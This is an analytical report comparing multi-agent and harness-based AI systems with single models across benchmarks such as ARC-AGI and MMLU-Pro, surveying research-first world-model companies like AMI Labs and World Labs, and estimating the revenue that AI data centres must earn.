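A developer following the formula would have lost six to nine points compared with the best team, and with GPT-5.2 would have done better using a single agent. The 45% rule worked better here. GPT-5.2, right at the threshold, gained three points from the best team, while the two Gemini models gained 14 each.

### Evidence in favour of teams

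Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* that teams use computing power better than a single model does. They compared ways of using more compute on a question, testing Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. They matched the methods by estimated computing time, up to about 20 times what a single answer takes.

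| Method | How it works | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | The model reasons step by step once | 64.3% |
| Self-consistency | The model answers 10 times and the most common answer wins | 68.7% |
| Debate | 4 copies answer, read each other's answers and revise | 70.0% |
| Mixture-of-agents | 5 copies answer, then rewrite their answers over further layers, and a last copy combines them | 71.4% |

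Self-consistency scored 1.3 points below debate and 2.7 points below mixture-of-agents. Each score has a margin of error of about three points, so neither gap is convincing on its own, though the ranking was similar on a second benchmark. Self-refinement, in which the model criticises and rewrites its own answer, did worse than answering once.

The same experiments also provide good evidence for scaling. No arrangement of the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama reached 53% accuracy, even when it used more computing time than a single answer from the larger model, which scored 64.3%. In a mixed team, replacing the copies that propose answers with small ones cut accuracy from 71.4% to 52.9%, because the large final copy could not make up for weak proposals. Replacing only the final copy cut accuracy to 69.6%.

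Liu and colleagues give a theory of when teams should win on an equal budget. They consider yes-or-no questions and measure an agent by its edge, the percentage of answers it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong. An agent that is right 55% of the time has an edge of 10 points. Agents vote in small groups, the winners of those votes vote again, and so on up a tree. While the edge is small, each layer of voting multiplies it by about:

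> gain per layer = γ × (ρ + (1 − ρ) × c)

Here γ is how reliably messages get through and ρ is how strongly the agents' mistakes coincide, both from 0 to 1. The constant c depends on group size and is 1.5 for three voters and 1.875 for five.

With groups of five, γ of 0.9 and ρ of 0.2, the gain is 1.53, so a 10-point edge becomes about 15. Each layer needs five times as many agents, so doubling the number of agents raises the edge by about 20%. If doubling one agent's budget instead would raise its edge by more than 20%, the single agent does better, but if the increase would be smaller, a large enough team does better.

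If the agents share more of their mistakes, with ρ at 0.6, doubling their number raises the edge by only 9%. If γ also falls to 0.7, the gain per layer is below one, and every extra layer makes the answer worse. Liu and colleagues call this change from improvement to collapse a phase transition. They also proved that in this kind of voting, doubling the number of agents cannot raise the edge by more than about 41%, however large the groups.

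The tests of the theory used simulated voters, not language models, and nobody has measured γ and ρ for most real systems. The theory also assumes that a majority vote decides the answer. A reliable checker is far more powerful than a vote because it needs only one right answer. If each attempt has a 20% chance of being right and the attempts fail independently, ten attempts include a right answer 89% of the time. On a yes-or-no question, a majority vote over those attempts would be right less than 20% of the time.

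### Why the results disagree

The most obvious reason is that the tasks differ. A multiple-choice question contains everything the model needs. Wrong answers are spread over several options while right answers agree, so combining answers removes errors. In PlanCraft or software repair, each action changes the situation, and agents working separately soon have different views of it.

The budgets also differ. Kim and colleagues divided an average of 4,800 tokens among three or four agents, while Wunderlich and colleagues let every copy write a complete answer. In Liu and colleagues' terms, an agent with very few tokens probably gains a lot from more, so splitting its budget would probably hurt performance. The self-refinement result suggests that a model that has already written a full answer may gain little from writing more, so the money may be better spent on more copies. Neither experiment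 measured this directly.

The two studies also tested models from different generations. Wunderlich and colleagues used Llama 3.1, which is not a reasoning model, and say they don't know whether their findings carry over to models that already reason at length before answering. Most of the models Kim and colleagues tested were newer and stronger.

Work on machine-checked software helps separate the benefit of a checker from the benefit of a team of models. In *WybeCoder* (Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues, 2026), models wrote programs and proofs that the programs were correct, and Lean, a proof checker, showed exactly where a proof failed. With 32 attempts at refinement, this approach solved 55% of Verina, a benchmark of such tasks, compared with 18% for the best earlier system. The method also used an automatic solver for routine parts of the proofs, so the improvement can't be attributed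 to Lean's feedback alone.

Gloeckle and colleagues then compared agents that worked through a whole problem with a team that split the proof into parts and gave each part to a separate agent. Both had the same checker.

| Model | Whole-problem agents | Team with divided proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.1% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5 | 64.6% | 57.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.3% | 51.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.6% | 57.7% |

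The team of agents that divided the work could use up to 1,024 turns per problem, compared with 512 for agents that each worked on the whole problem, but the team still did worse with three of the four models. On harder problems, such as proving a sorting algorithm correct, the team kept improving over hundreds of model calls, though Gloeckle and colleagues describe this evidence as anecdotal. Dividing the work may therefore help only when a job is too long for one agent, while a good checker helped whether or not the work was divided.

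### How long Poetiq's lead lasted

A component that helps today may be unnecessary once the next model is released. The clearest example is from ARC-AGI-2, the benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles on which Poetiq put a refinement loop around Gemini 3 Pro.

Developers had built specialised systems for these puzzles before Poetiq. Two of these systems evolved a candidate program for each puzzle, one in plain English and the other in Python. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and its slower Deep Think version far outperformed both in November 2025. Poetiq then overtook Google's models on December 5, when ARC Prize announced its verified score of 54%.

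| Date | Solver | Type | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Model | 31% | $0.81 |
| December 5, 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro in Poetiq's loop | System | 54% | $31 |
| December 11, 2025 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Model | 52.9% | Not stated |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Model | 69.2% | $3.47 |
| Early 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Model | 77.1% | $0.96 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | Model | 83.3% | Not stated |

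Poetiq's lead lasted six days. OpenAI then released GPT-5.2, which came within about a point of Poetiq's score, and GPT-5.2 Pro, which cost more than GPT-5.2 but matched Poetiq's score at about half the price of Poetiq's system. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* gives the previous version's score as 17.6%, so most of the improvement came in a single release. By early 2026, about three months after Poetiq's result, ordinary models were well ahead.

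Gemini 3.1 Pro, a later version of the model inside Poetiq's loop, solved 23 more puzzles in every hundred than Poetiq's system did, at about a thirtieth of the cost. *Gemini Takes the Lead*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro used roughly as many tokens as its predecessor on a broad set of tests. Its improvement on those tests therefore seems to come from a better model, not from a loop hidden inside it.

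Something similar happened on the easier ARC-AGI-1. According to an ARC Prize post that the developer Simon Willison quoted, OpenAI's o3 cost about $4,500 a puzzle in its most expensive run, and a year later GPT-5.2 Pro scored slightly higher (90.5%) for $11.64 a puzzle, about 390 times less.

These comparisons use "model" loosely for the Pro versions. OpenAI charges 12 times as much per token for GPT-5.2 Pro as for GPT-5.2. That price would make sense if Pro ran many attempts at once and combined them, but OpenAI doesn't publish how it works. Some apparent cases of one model replacing a system may therefore be one system replacing another.

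The models may also have learned the benchmark from their training data. ARC Prize (2025) noticed that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the puzzles' standard colour names in its reasoning, although the test had given it only numbers. ARC Prize took this as strong evidence that ARC data was well represented in the model's training, but couldn't tell whether that was deliberate. A model that matches a multi-component system on a public benchmark may therefore still do worse than that system on a company's private work.

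### Two systems at the mathematical olympiad

Google DeepMind took a year to replace the specialised system it used at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. That system had two programs. AlphaProof wrote proofs that the Lean proof checker verified, and AlphaGeometry 2 combined a language model with a program that makes logical deductions about diagrams. People first translated the problems into formal language. The programs solved four of the six problems and scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal, but took up to three days on some problems.

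In 2025, the company entered an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think. The model read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary English, within the contest's limit of 4.5 hours per session. It solved five problems for 35 points, enough for gold. The company no longer needed the translators, the formal language or a separate geometry program.

Deep Think explores several lines of reasoning in parallel before it settles on an answer, so the comparison is not a pure case of one model replacing several parts. Google had moved the orchestration inside the product. Lean had guaranteed that AlphaProof's proofs were valid, but human graders had to read Deep Think's. Human grading is acceptable for six problems a year, but a company that wants thousands of correct programs would miss the automatic checker, which is why Gloeckle and colleagues kept Lean. The problems also differed between the two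 years, so the scores aren't exactly comparable.

### One model with two harnesses

Results on ARC-AGI-3, the interactive version of the benchmark, suggest a different answer. Its games come without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal by experimenting. When it launched in March 2026, people could solve every game and the best AI scored 0.26%, according to ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

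OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came close to solving ARC-AGI-3 within months, but its score depended heavily on the software around the model, called the harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The provider's harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long histories. The costs are for a full test run, rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

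| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider's harness | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |

Keeping the model's reasoning mattered more than how much it reasoned. The lowest of these effort settings with the provider's harness beat the highest with the standard harness by 35 points, and cost less. On the games the model solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the provider's, presumably because it didn't have to redo its earlier reasoning.

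GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, raised the scores to 70.3% with the standard harness and 100% with the one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to the ARC Prize results quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The gap between the harnesses shrank from 37 points to 30 because the higher score had almost no room left to rise, so the newer result doesn't show that the harness matters less for better models. Better memory still raised the score more than the move from GPT-6 to GPT-6.2, which added eight points on the standard harness.

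However, the harness works by preserving reasoning that people outside OpenAI can't see, so an independent company can use this feature but can't build it. ARC Prize predicted in 2025 that general improvements of this kind would move "behind the API", into the service that model suppliers sell.

### Do models absorb their components?

One reading of this history is that components make up for a model's weaknesses only until a better model arrives. For example, a developer adds a loop because a model makes careless mistakes, and the next model makes fewer of them. The ARC-AGI-2 scores, the olympiad results, the 45% threshold and Sutton's argument in *The Bitter Lesson* all fit this reading. If it is right, a company that builds an elaborate harness could get the same capability for much less money by waiting.

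The other reading is that better models make good components more valuable. ARC Prize found that outside developers could meaningfully improve the reliability of models released in late 2025, such as Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, by adding a refinement loop. Poetiq's loop brought similar gains to both models. Systems also stayed ahead on ARC-AGI-2 after single models had passed Poetiq's score. IntuitionLabs lists 95.1% for a system by Imbue and 97.9% for one by Confluence Lab, when the best models scored about 84%. IntuitionLabs doesn't state whether ARC Prize verified those two scores, and the companies may have used easier puzzles. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8%.

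Whether the value of added components is rising or falling depends partly on whether it is measured in points gained or in the share of failures removed. Poetiq's loop added 23 points to a score of 31%, while Confluence Lab's system was about 13 points ahead of the best model, so the gain in points shrank. But Poetiq's loop removed a third of the base model's failures, and Confluence Lab's system had 86% fewer failures than the best model. For long jobs, a component that fixes the last few errors can be worth more than one that fixes many errors in a weak model. In a job of ten dependent steps, raising each step's reliability from 84.6% to 97.9% would raise the chance of finishing from 19% to 81%, while raising it from 31% to 54% would leave the chance below 1%.

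The evidence fits both readings because components supply different things. Some make up for weak reasoning. Examples are a prompt to think step by step, a round of self-criticism and a debate between copies of the same model. A better model can learn to do all of these itself, and suppliers have good reason to train it to. Self-refinement had already stopped improving results with Llama 3.1.

Other components supply information that a model can't contain, however capable it becomes. A test suite checks whether a particular program works, Lean checks whether a particular proof is valid, and a company's records hold facts that were never in the training data. ARC Prize expects the best results on specific tasks to keep coming from specialised knowledge and checkers outside the model, even as suppliers take over the general-purpose loops. That seems right, though it leaves a smaller business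 for companies that sell only orchestration.

Models are also starting to build such components. In a third harness that let it run code, GPT-6 Astra wrote its own tools for each game, with no developer designing them. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program for finding routes, then added others for combat and for predicting the guards' patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. Models could therefore replace hand-written tools even where such tools stay useful, although the earlier test of models revising their own harnesses produced only modest gains.

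Whether added components are worth buying often depends on how long the work can wait. In December 2025, Poetiq's loop cost about $57 for each puzzle it solved. A few months later, Gemini 3.1 Pro cost about $1.25. Paying for the loop made sense only if having the answer a few months sooner was worth at least $56. That could easily be true for a fault that has stopped a factory, but probably not for a backlog of minor software bugs.

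## What do bets on new modular designs cost?

Poetiq could adapt its loop to a new model within hours because every part of the system already existed. Some researchers are betting on designs with parts that nobody has built yet. They may work for years before they have a whole system to test, and the idea may be wrong, though they will often find that out before anyone has paid for a data centre.

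### Research risk and scale-up risk

Research risk is the chance that an idea doesn't work at any size. Scale-up risk is the chance that an idea works in small tests but falls short, technically or commercially, once someone pays for the full-size version.

A developer that trains a larger version of a familiar architecture mostly takes on scale-up risk, which hurt OpenAI with GPT-4.5. A new modular design carries research risk first, while spending is still low, and then scale-up risk if the research succeeds. A team that builds an orchestration layer around a rented model has little of either risk. Its bigger problem is that the next model may make the layer unnecessary.

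Suppose 20 researchers each cost $1 million a year and use another $1 million a year in compute. Over three years they would spend $120 million, about an eighth of the estimated $940 million cost of Grok 4's final training run. If the idea fails, the financial loss is limited to that $120 million, but the lost time may matter more, because general models will have had three years to improve.

The more uninvented parts a design needs, the more likely it is to fail. If it needs four inventions, and each independently has a 60% chance of working, the chance that all four work is 13% (0.6⁴). If the company can sell a useful product that needs only two particular inventions, the chance rises to 36% (0.6²). The 60% is hypothetical, but the example shows why a company would look for a product that needs only part of its design.

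### LeCun's six modules

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, outlined the best-known design of this kind in February 2022. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes its six modules. The self-driving car in the table is an illustration.

| Module | Job | In a self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Estimates the current state of the world from sensors | Locates the lane and nearby cars |
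| World model | Fills in what the sensors miss and predicts what could happen next, including after each possible action | Predicts that a car nearing a stop sign may or may not stop |
| Cost | Gives each predicted future a single score for "discomfort" | Gives a collision a very high score |
| Actor | Looks for the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost and outputs the first one | Brakes gently |
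| Short-term memory | Keeps the current and predicted states and their costs | Holds the last known position of a cyclist |
| Configurator | Sets up the other modules for the task | Tunes perception to kerbs and gaps for parking |

After each action, the cycle can start again with new sensor readings. One part of the cost module measures immediate harm, such as damage or a broken rule, and training never changes it. The other part, the critic, learns to predict how much of that harm will occur later.

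LeCun wants all six modules to be differentiable, which means a computer can calculate how a small change in one part would change the final cost. The actor can then improve a plan by adjusting each action to lower the predicted cost, instead of trying plans at random. He also wants the system to plan at several levels. An upper level might set the goal of reaching the motorway, and a lower level would work out the steering.

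LeCun presents the fixed goals as a safety advantage. In an interview quoted in VentureBeat's *Three ways AI is learning to understand the physical world*, he said of systems built this way that "the only thing they can do is accomplish those goals". But such a system will pursue the wrong thing if its designers write the goals badly or its world model predicts inaccurately.

Much of the design was unfinished in 2022. Meta AI said researchers still had to work out how to train the critic, how to build and train the configurator, and how to use the memory. It suggested that training world models might be the main challenge for AI over the coming decades and offered "no guarantees of success".

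### What joint-embedding prediction trains

LeCun's method for training the world model is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A generative model trained on two neighbouring stretches of video, x and y, learns to produce y in full, including details such as the position of every leaf on a tree. A JEPA instead passes each stretch through an encoder, a network that turns it into a list of numbers called a representation, which can leave out such details. A predictor then learns to work out the representation of y from that of x.

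The encoder can also leave out everything, a failure researchers call collapse. If it gave every video the same representation, the predictor would always be right, but the system would have learned nothing.

To prevent it, LeCun's method balances four aims. The representations of x and y should each keep as much information as possible about their inputs, and the representation of y should be as easy as possible to predict from that of x. The predictor also gets an extra input, z, for information about y that isn't in x, such as which way another car will turn. Varying z produces a range of plausible futures. The fourth aim is to limit the information in z, because otherwise z could contain the whole answer and the predictor could work without using x.

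Balancing these aims takes a lot of trial and error. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, simplified the job. With LeCun as a co-author, they trained a JEPA directly from raw pixels using only two terms:

> loss = error in predicting the next representation + λ × distance of the representations from a bell curve

The second term prevents collapse, because identical representations could not form a bell curve. Its weight, λ, is the only setting in the loss that researchers have to tune. The only earlier method that trained the whole system from pixels had six. Testing every combination of five values per setting would take 15,625 runs with six settings and five runs with one.

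LeWorldModel has 15 million parameters and trains on one chip in a few hours. At $3 per chip-hour, a five-hour run would cost $15, so a university group could afford to test the central idea hundreds of times. Across a range of 2D and 3D control tasks, the model was competitive with world models built on large pre-trained networks and planned up to 48 times faster.

Other small-scale results are also encouraging. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, cites an analysis which found that JEPA's ability to plan depends on predicting representations instead of pixels and on including the agent's actions in the prediction. It also cites a study which found that video models learn about actions from being trained to predict, not from being trained to reconstruct the picture. But a version of JEPA that represents several possible futures, as a self-driving car must at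 a stop sign, is supported only by theory and toy experiments.

### AMI Labs

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to pursue this research at his own Paris-based company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs). In December, the company was seeking €500 million (about $586 million), according to *AI whiz Yann LeCun is already targeting a $3.5 billion valuation* (Smith, 2025).

AMI got far more. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reported in March that the company, then less than three months old, had raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the investment. The new investors therefore own about 23% of it. They include Jeff Bezos's investment firm, Nvidia and Toyota's venture fund, according to AMI Labs' *Official launch* (2026).

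AMI started with about a dozen employees, according to The Decoder's *Investors bet $1 billion on Yann LeCun's vision for AI beyond LLMs*. If each cost $1 million a year, the money would pay them for 86 years, so investors were clearly funding hiring and compute. With 100 staff at the same cost per person and $200 million a year of compute, the money would last about 3.4 years.

The research is older than the company. AMI grew out of a project inside Meta's research lab, LeCun said in Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026), so Meta had already paid for the early work. Nearly five years after the 2022 proposal, nobody has announced a working system with all six modules.

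AMI's public results are limited. In early June it had no product and a research agenda measured in years, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). Two papers from LeCun's research circle appeared in late May. One gave a formal proof about the target of JEPA training, and the other, a benchmark, found that current world models are brittle. Tech Times also reports that the architecture's guarantees depend heavily on how developers train it.

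AMI has published no timetable. In June, LeCun said of the company's aims, "It's not going to happen next year", which seems to rule out 2027. In September, AMI's co-founder Michael Rabbat said the company was still doing research and did not plan to announce products or dates, according to Cadena 3's *Las empresas de modelos mundiales mantienen secretos sobre sus innovaciones tecnológicas*. AMI has begun some work in manufacturing and biomedicine. Nabla, a health-technology company co-founded by AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, will get early access to AMI's models.

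Secrecy makes commercial sense because a visible success would attract competitors, but it leaves outsiders with no milestones for judging whether the research risk is falling.

### Other research-first companies

Several other companies making different bets have raised large sums for research that is years from paying for itself or had barely started.

| Company | Bet | Started | Money raised | Output |
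|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | Modular design | About December 2025 | $1.03 billion | No product |
| Odyssey | Shared world model with separate controllers | 2023 | $310 million in June 2026 | Public preview of Odyssey-3 |
| World Labs | Single architecture for 3D worlds | 2024 | $1.23 billion | Marble, a commercial product, and the Atlas model |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Training method | A new lab in April 2026 | $1.1 billion | No product announced at the time of its funding |
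| Mirendil | AI agents that do the research | Launched June 2026 | $1.2 billion | A base model and a research platform |

Odyssey has come closest to a working modular system. Its model, Odyssey-3, generates interactive environments, and developers attach a specialised controller for each use, such as operating a robot arm or a drone. According to Inc. Russia, the company reported that a few dozen hours of demonstrations were enough to train an AI to operate several robot arms. The robots also recovered from failed grasps that were not in the training data. A controller trained on about two hours of recordings from one video game could play another game without further training.

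Odyssey's benchmark scores should be treated with more caution. Odyssey-3 scored 66.1 on a test of physical behaviour in a single run, generating eight videos for each problem and selecting one. The benchmark's rules require four runs for a score to count as a record. Without the selection step, Odyssey-3 averaged 63.4 over four runs. The public preview offers only the environments, and robotics uses need further development.

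World Labs, co-founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, is the furthest along commercially. It raised $230 million within four months and a total of $1.23 billion by February 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Why AMD is buying World Labs*. In September the chipmaker AMD agreed to buy it for $8.2 billion in shares, according to CNA's *AMD to buy Fei-Fei Li's World Labs in $8.2 billion bet*, and the companies expect to complete the sale by the end of the year. The price is almost seven times what World Labs had raised, but an ordinary buyer might have paid less, since AMD was already an investor and a supplier and wants the lab's expertise to guide its chip designs.

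Ineffable Intelligence is betting on a training method. Its founder, David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, wants to build a "superlearner" that acquires knowledge and skills without human data, according to PulseAugur's *Advanced Machine Intelligence*. AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way. But a program can score every game of Go because the game has exact rules and a clear winner, and most real work doesn't have these.

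*Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M* (Dina, 2026) reports that investors valued Ineffable at $5.1 billion in April. Emulate was at an even earlier stage. Former DeepMind researchers founded it in August, and a month later it was in talks to raise up to $700 million at a pre-money valuation of $3 billion or more, according to the same article. The parties had not settled the terms, but the talks show how much investors will offer a team that has had almost no time to produce results.

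Mirendil fits the categories least well because it wants AI agents to do most of the engineering at an AI lab, which makes its main product closer to an orchestration layer than to a new kind of model. Rojas (2026) reports in *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch* that one researcher working with agents trained the Mirendil-Base model from scratch in three and a half months. The compute cost less than $10 million, including the experiments, the final run, the agents' tokens and the data processing. Rojas points out that much of the case for the $1 billion Series A rests on this single result.

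### Would success still need frontier-scale compute?

The early research can be very cheap, as LeWorldModel's single chip and Mirendil's $10 million suggest, but a successful design may still need a lot of compute to compete.

The clearest example is World Labs, whose latest model, Atlas, is one transformer trained from scratch on text, images, video and 3D data. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) reports that the model's performance improves with more training compute, and the company expects the trend to continue. World Labs therefore now has its own scaling strategy. Tom's Hardware's *AMD acquires AI legend Fei-Fei Li's World Labs for $8.2 billion* quotes Li as saying the lab needed to get "closer to the hardware", and the AMD deal brings it closer.

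AMI's $1.03 billion in funding looks small by this standard. Anthropic spent about that much each month in the first half of 2026 on compute for training, research and internal use. If AMI spent all its funding on compute, and put the same share into final training runs as OpenAI, MiniMax or Z.ai did, those runs would cost between $99 million and $234 million in total. That is a tenth to a quarter of the estimate for Grok 4.

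LeCun's design could need less compute. He has long argued that current systems learn wastefully, and Meta AI's account compares a teenager, who learns to drive in about 20 hours, with driving systems that need millions or billions of labelled examples. A world model that leaves out unpredictable detail might get by with a smaller network. But if a design works and improves with compute, competitors will buy more compute for it, so costs wouldn't stay low for long. The savings might last longer in a narrow field, such as controlling one type of factory equipment, where a small model is good enough.

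Odyssey's design suggests that most of the money would go to the shared world model, which has to learn from internet video, games and physics simulators, while each controller needs only hours of data. A language model with an orchestration layer on top has a similar cost structure, in which many inexpensive products share one expensive part. A company that succeeds with a design like Odyssey's would face scale-up risk on the shared part, just as Anthropic and OpenAI do.

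Mirendil's research platform runs Anthropic's and OpenAI's models as well as its own. If the agents that helped train Mirendil-Base relied on those models, the company's $10 million includes the token fees but not the billions of dollars other companies spent developing the models. The result supports the claim that frontier models make research cheaper more strongly than the claim that a new lab can do without them.

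Chip and cloud suppliers have invested in nearly all these companies. Nvidia invested in AMI, World Labs and Mirendil, AMD's venture arm invested in Odyssey, and Google invested in Mirendil and supplies it with computing. These suppliers would earn more if a new design succeeded and needed a lot of hardware, so their investments are weaker evidence that the research is promising than those of ordinary investors.

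### Could language models get there anyway?

AMI's value depends partly on LeCun's claim that language models won't reach human-level ability. According to Tech Times, in January 2026 he called the idea that scaling them could achieve this "simply false". By June he was more cautious and told the VivaTech conference that better language models could be one path but "kind of a slow way".

One of his arguments is that training only on text can't produce human-level intelligence. Public internet text comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly what a child takes in through the eyes in four years, he said in Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*. But this comparison treats every byte as equally useful, even though one moment of vision is usually almost identical to the next, while text condenses what many people have learned. General models can also now learn from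 images and from practice with tools, not only from text.

His stronger argument is that an agent has to predict the consequences of its actions, which he says language models cannot do. This is hard to reconcile with one of the ARC-AGI-3 games, in which GPT-6 Astra wrote a program to predict the guards' movements, in effect a small world model.

However, a program can describe the games' rules exactly. In October, LeCun granted that language models excel at predictable sequences such as coding and mathematics, according to The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026). He pointed instead to robots, which still can't do what a ten-year-old can, and to the lack of cars that can drive themselves anywhere. General models have had their best results of 2026 on software, mathematics and games, so those results do little to refute this narrower claim.

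AMI's investors may need only the narrower claim to be true. AMI wants to sell systems for factories, robots, wearable devices and health care, so it can succeed even if language models outdo people at every kind of office work. But it needs language models to remain weak in the physical world until its own products are ready, and language models have improved far faster than most forecasters expected.

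AMI's more immediate rivals are companies that train generative models on video and 3D data. LeCun argues that such models fail on continuous, noisy data because they try to predict too much detail. Yet World Labs reports that Atlas outperforms the best specialised models at reconstructing real scenes in 3D, and Odyssey's model has guided robot arms. Neither result shows that a generative model can plan reliably over long periods, where JEPA should have the advantage. But World Labs sells a product and Odyssey has a public preview, while AMI has yet to demonstrate its advantage outside small experiments.

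## How do investors and analysts price the two strategies?

AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion before it had a product, while Anthropic raised more than a hundred times as much in November, when it already had quarterly revenue of $17 billion. Investors use four main methods to judge such different investments. Required revenue is what a project must earn to repay its cost and give investors a return. Trend extrapolation extends past growth into the future. Credit pricing uses the interest that lenders charge to estimate the chance that a borrower won't repay. Staged investment, which finance textbooks call real options, values the ability to stop after a small first payment.

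Most published estimates concern data centres and the companies that rent them, because these have contracts, accounts and a few years of revenue. Analysts have much less information for pricing multi-component systems.

### Required revenue for one gigawatt

Epoch AI's model data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. The capital recovery factor, which spreads the up-front cost over the site's life, gives the revenue it needs each year:

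> required revenue = up-front cost × capital recovery factor + running costs

If investors want a 10% return and everything lasts five years, the capital recovery factor is 0.264 and the site must earn about $10.9 billion a year. If everything lasts ten years, the factor is 0.163 and the figure falls to $7.1 billion. Epoch AI's other cost estimate, $44 billion per gigawatt, would raise the five-year figure to $12.5 billion.

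This is the rent the owner needs. The developer that rents the site must earn more than that, because it also pays staff and uses many of the chips for research. Anthropic earned $1.71 of revenue for each dollar it spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, a gigawatt rented for $10.9 billion would bring in about $18.7 billion of revenue.

The formula assumes that the site earns the same amount every year, but chips lose value as better ones appear. If the rent the site could charge fell 28% a year, the rate at which Cottier and colleagues assumed chips lose value, the site would have to earn about $17.9 billion in its first year to return 10% over five years, and its earnings would fall to $4.8 billion by the fifth. A five-year lease at a fixed rent moves this problem to the tenant, who pays the same rent in the last year even though a competitor could by then rent such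 machines for far less.

The formula also assumes that the rent starts as soon as the owner has spent the money. If the whole $38 billion sat idle for a year, the five-year figure would rise by about $1 billion a year.

The same calculation applies to an orchestration layer. Suppose Poetiq's up-front cost is the $45.8 million it raised, and it keeps 40 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for model calls. If its software stays useful for five years, it needs about $30 million of revenue a year. If the next generation of models makes the software worthless after one year, it needs $126 million in that year. Poetiq requires far less capital than a data centre, but nobody knows how long its software will stay useful.

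### How long do chips last?

Owners and their critics disagree most about the chips' useful life. The buildings will probably outlast the chips by a decade or more. If the $24 billion of servers and networking lasts five years and the $14 billion of buildings lasts fifteen, the required revenue is $9.1 billion a year.

Companies that own chips choose how many years to spread the cost over in their accounts. For a one-gigawatt site, spreading $24 billion over six years instead of three cuts the yearly charge from $8 billion to $4 billion, which raises reported profit in the early years without changing cash. Epoch AI based its server lifespans partly on the periods that big cloud companies disclose, so its yearly cost depends partly on the accounting choices of companies that report higher early profits when they assume longer chip lifespans.

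A chip's owner may keep running it long after newer chips have made it uncompetitive, as long as it earns more than its running costs. A site that starts out earning $10.9 billion a year in rent, with running costs of $0.9 billion a year, covers those costs until its rent has fallen by 92%. That would take more than seven years if rents fell 28% a year, and just under five if they fell 40%. But covering the running costs doesn't repay the lenders, so a site can be worth operating and still be a bad investment.

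Rising spot prices in 2026 favoured the owners by making even existing machines more valuable, but those prices come from a shortage. A chip's useful life depends on how many better chips other companies install, so the spending that developers hope will pay for scaling could also shorten the life of the chips they already use.

### Estimates for the whole industry

JPMorgan calculated in November 2025 that a 10% return on AI investment through 2030 would take about $650 billion of revenue a year. Tom's Hardware quotes the bank as saying this revenue would have to continue "into perpetuity". In January, J.P. Morgan Asset Management equated the figure to $35 a month from every iPhone user.

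Treating the investment as a perpetuity makes the required revenue look smaller than it is. Until June, JPMorgan expected spending of $5.1 trillion through 2030 (Estrada, 2026, *What bubble?*). A 10% return on that is $510 billion a year. At Epoch AI's prices, the money would build 134 gigawatts, which would cost $121 billion a year to run. The total of $631 billion a year is close to JPMorgan's figure, so the bank probably allowed little or nothing for replacing worn-out chips. If everything lasted five years, the requirement would be about $1.5 trillion a year.

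JPMorgan raised its spending estimate to $5.5 trillion in June, which proportionally raises the required revenue to about $700 billion. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) cites an estimate by the research firm Exponential View that the whole generative AI market was approaching $200 billion a year, so the market would have to grow to about 3.5 times that size. The combined annualized revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI grew by that factor in the first eight months of 2026, from $30 billion to $105 billion, so the requirement is demanding but not absurd.

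Bain & Company's *$2 trillion in new revenue needed to fund AI’s scaling trend* (2025) gives a figure three times as large. It expects the world to need another 200 gigawatts of computing for AI by 2030, and concludes that paying for it would take $2 trillion of revenue a year. That is $10 billion per gigawatt, close to the five-year result above. According to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Face $800 Billion Funding Shortfall, Says Bain Report*, Bain estimated that the world would still be $800 billion a year short even if American companies moved all the computing they run themselves to the cloud and put their savings from AI into new data centres.

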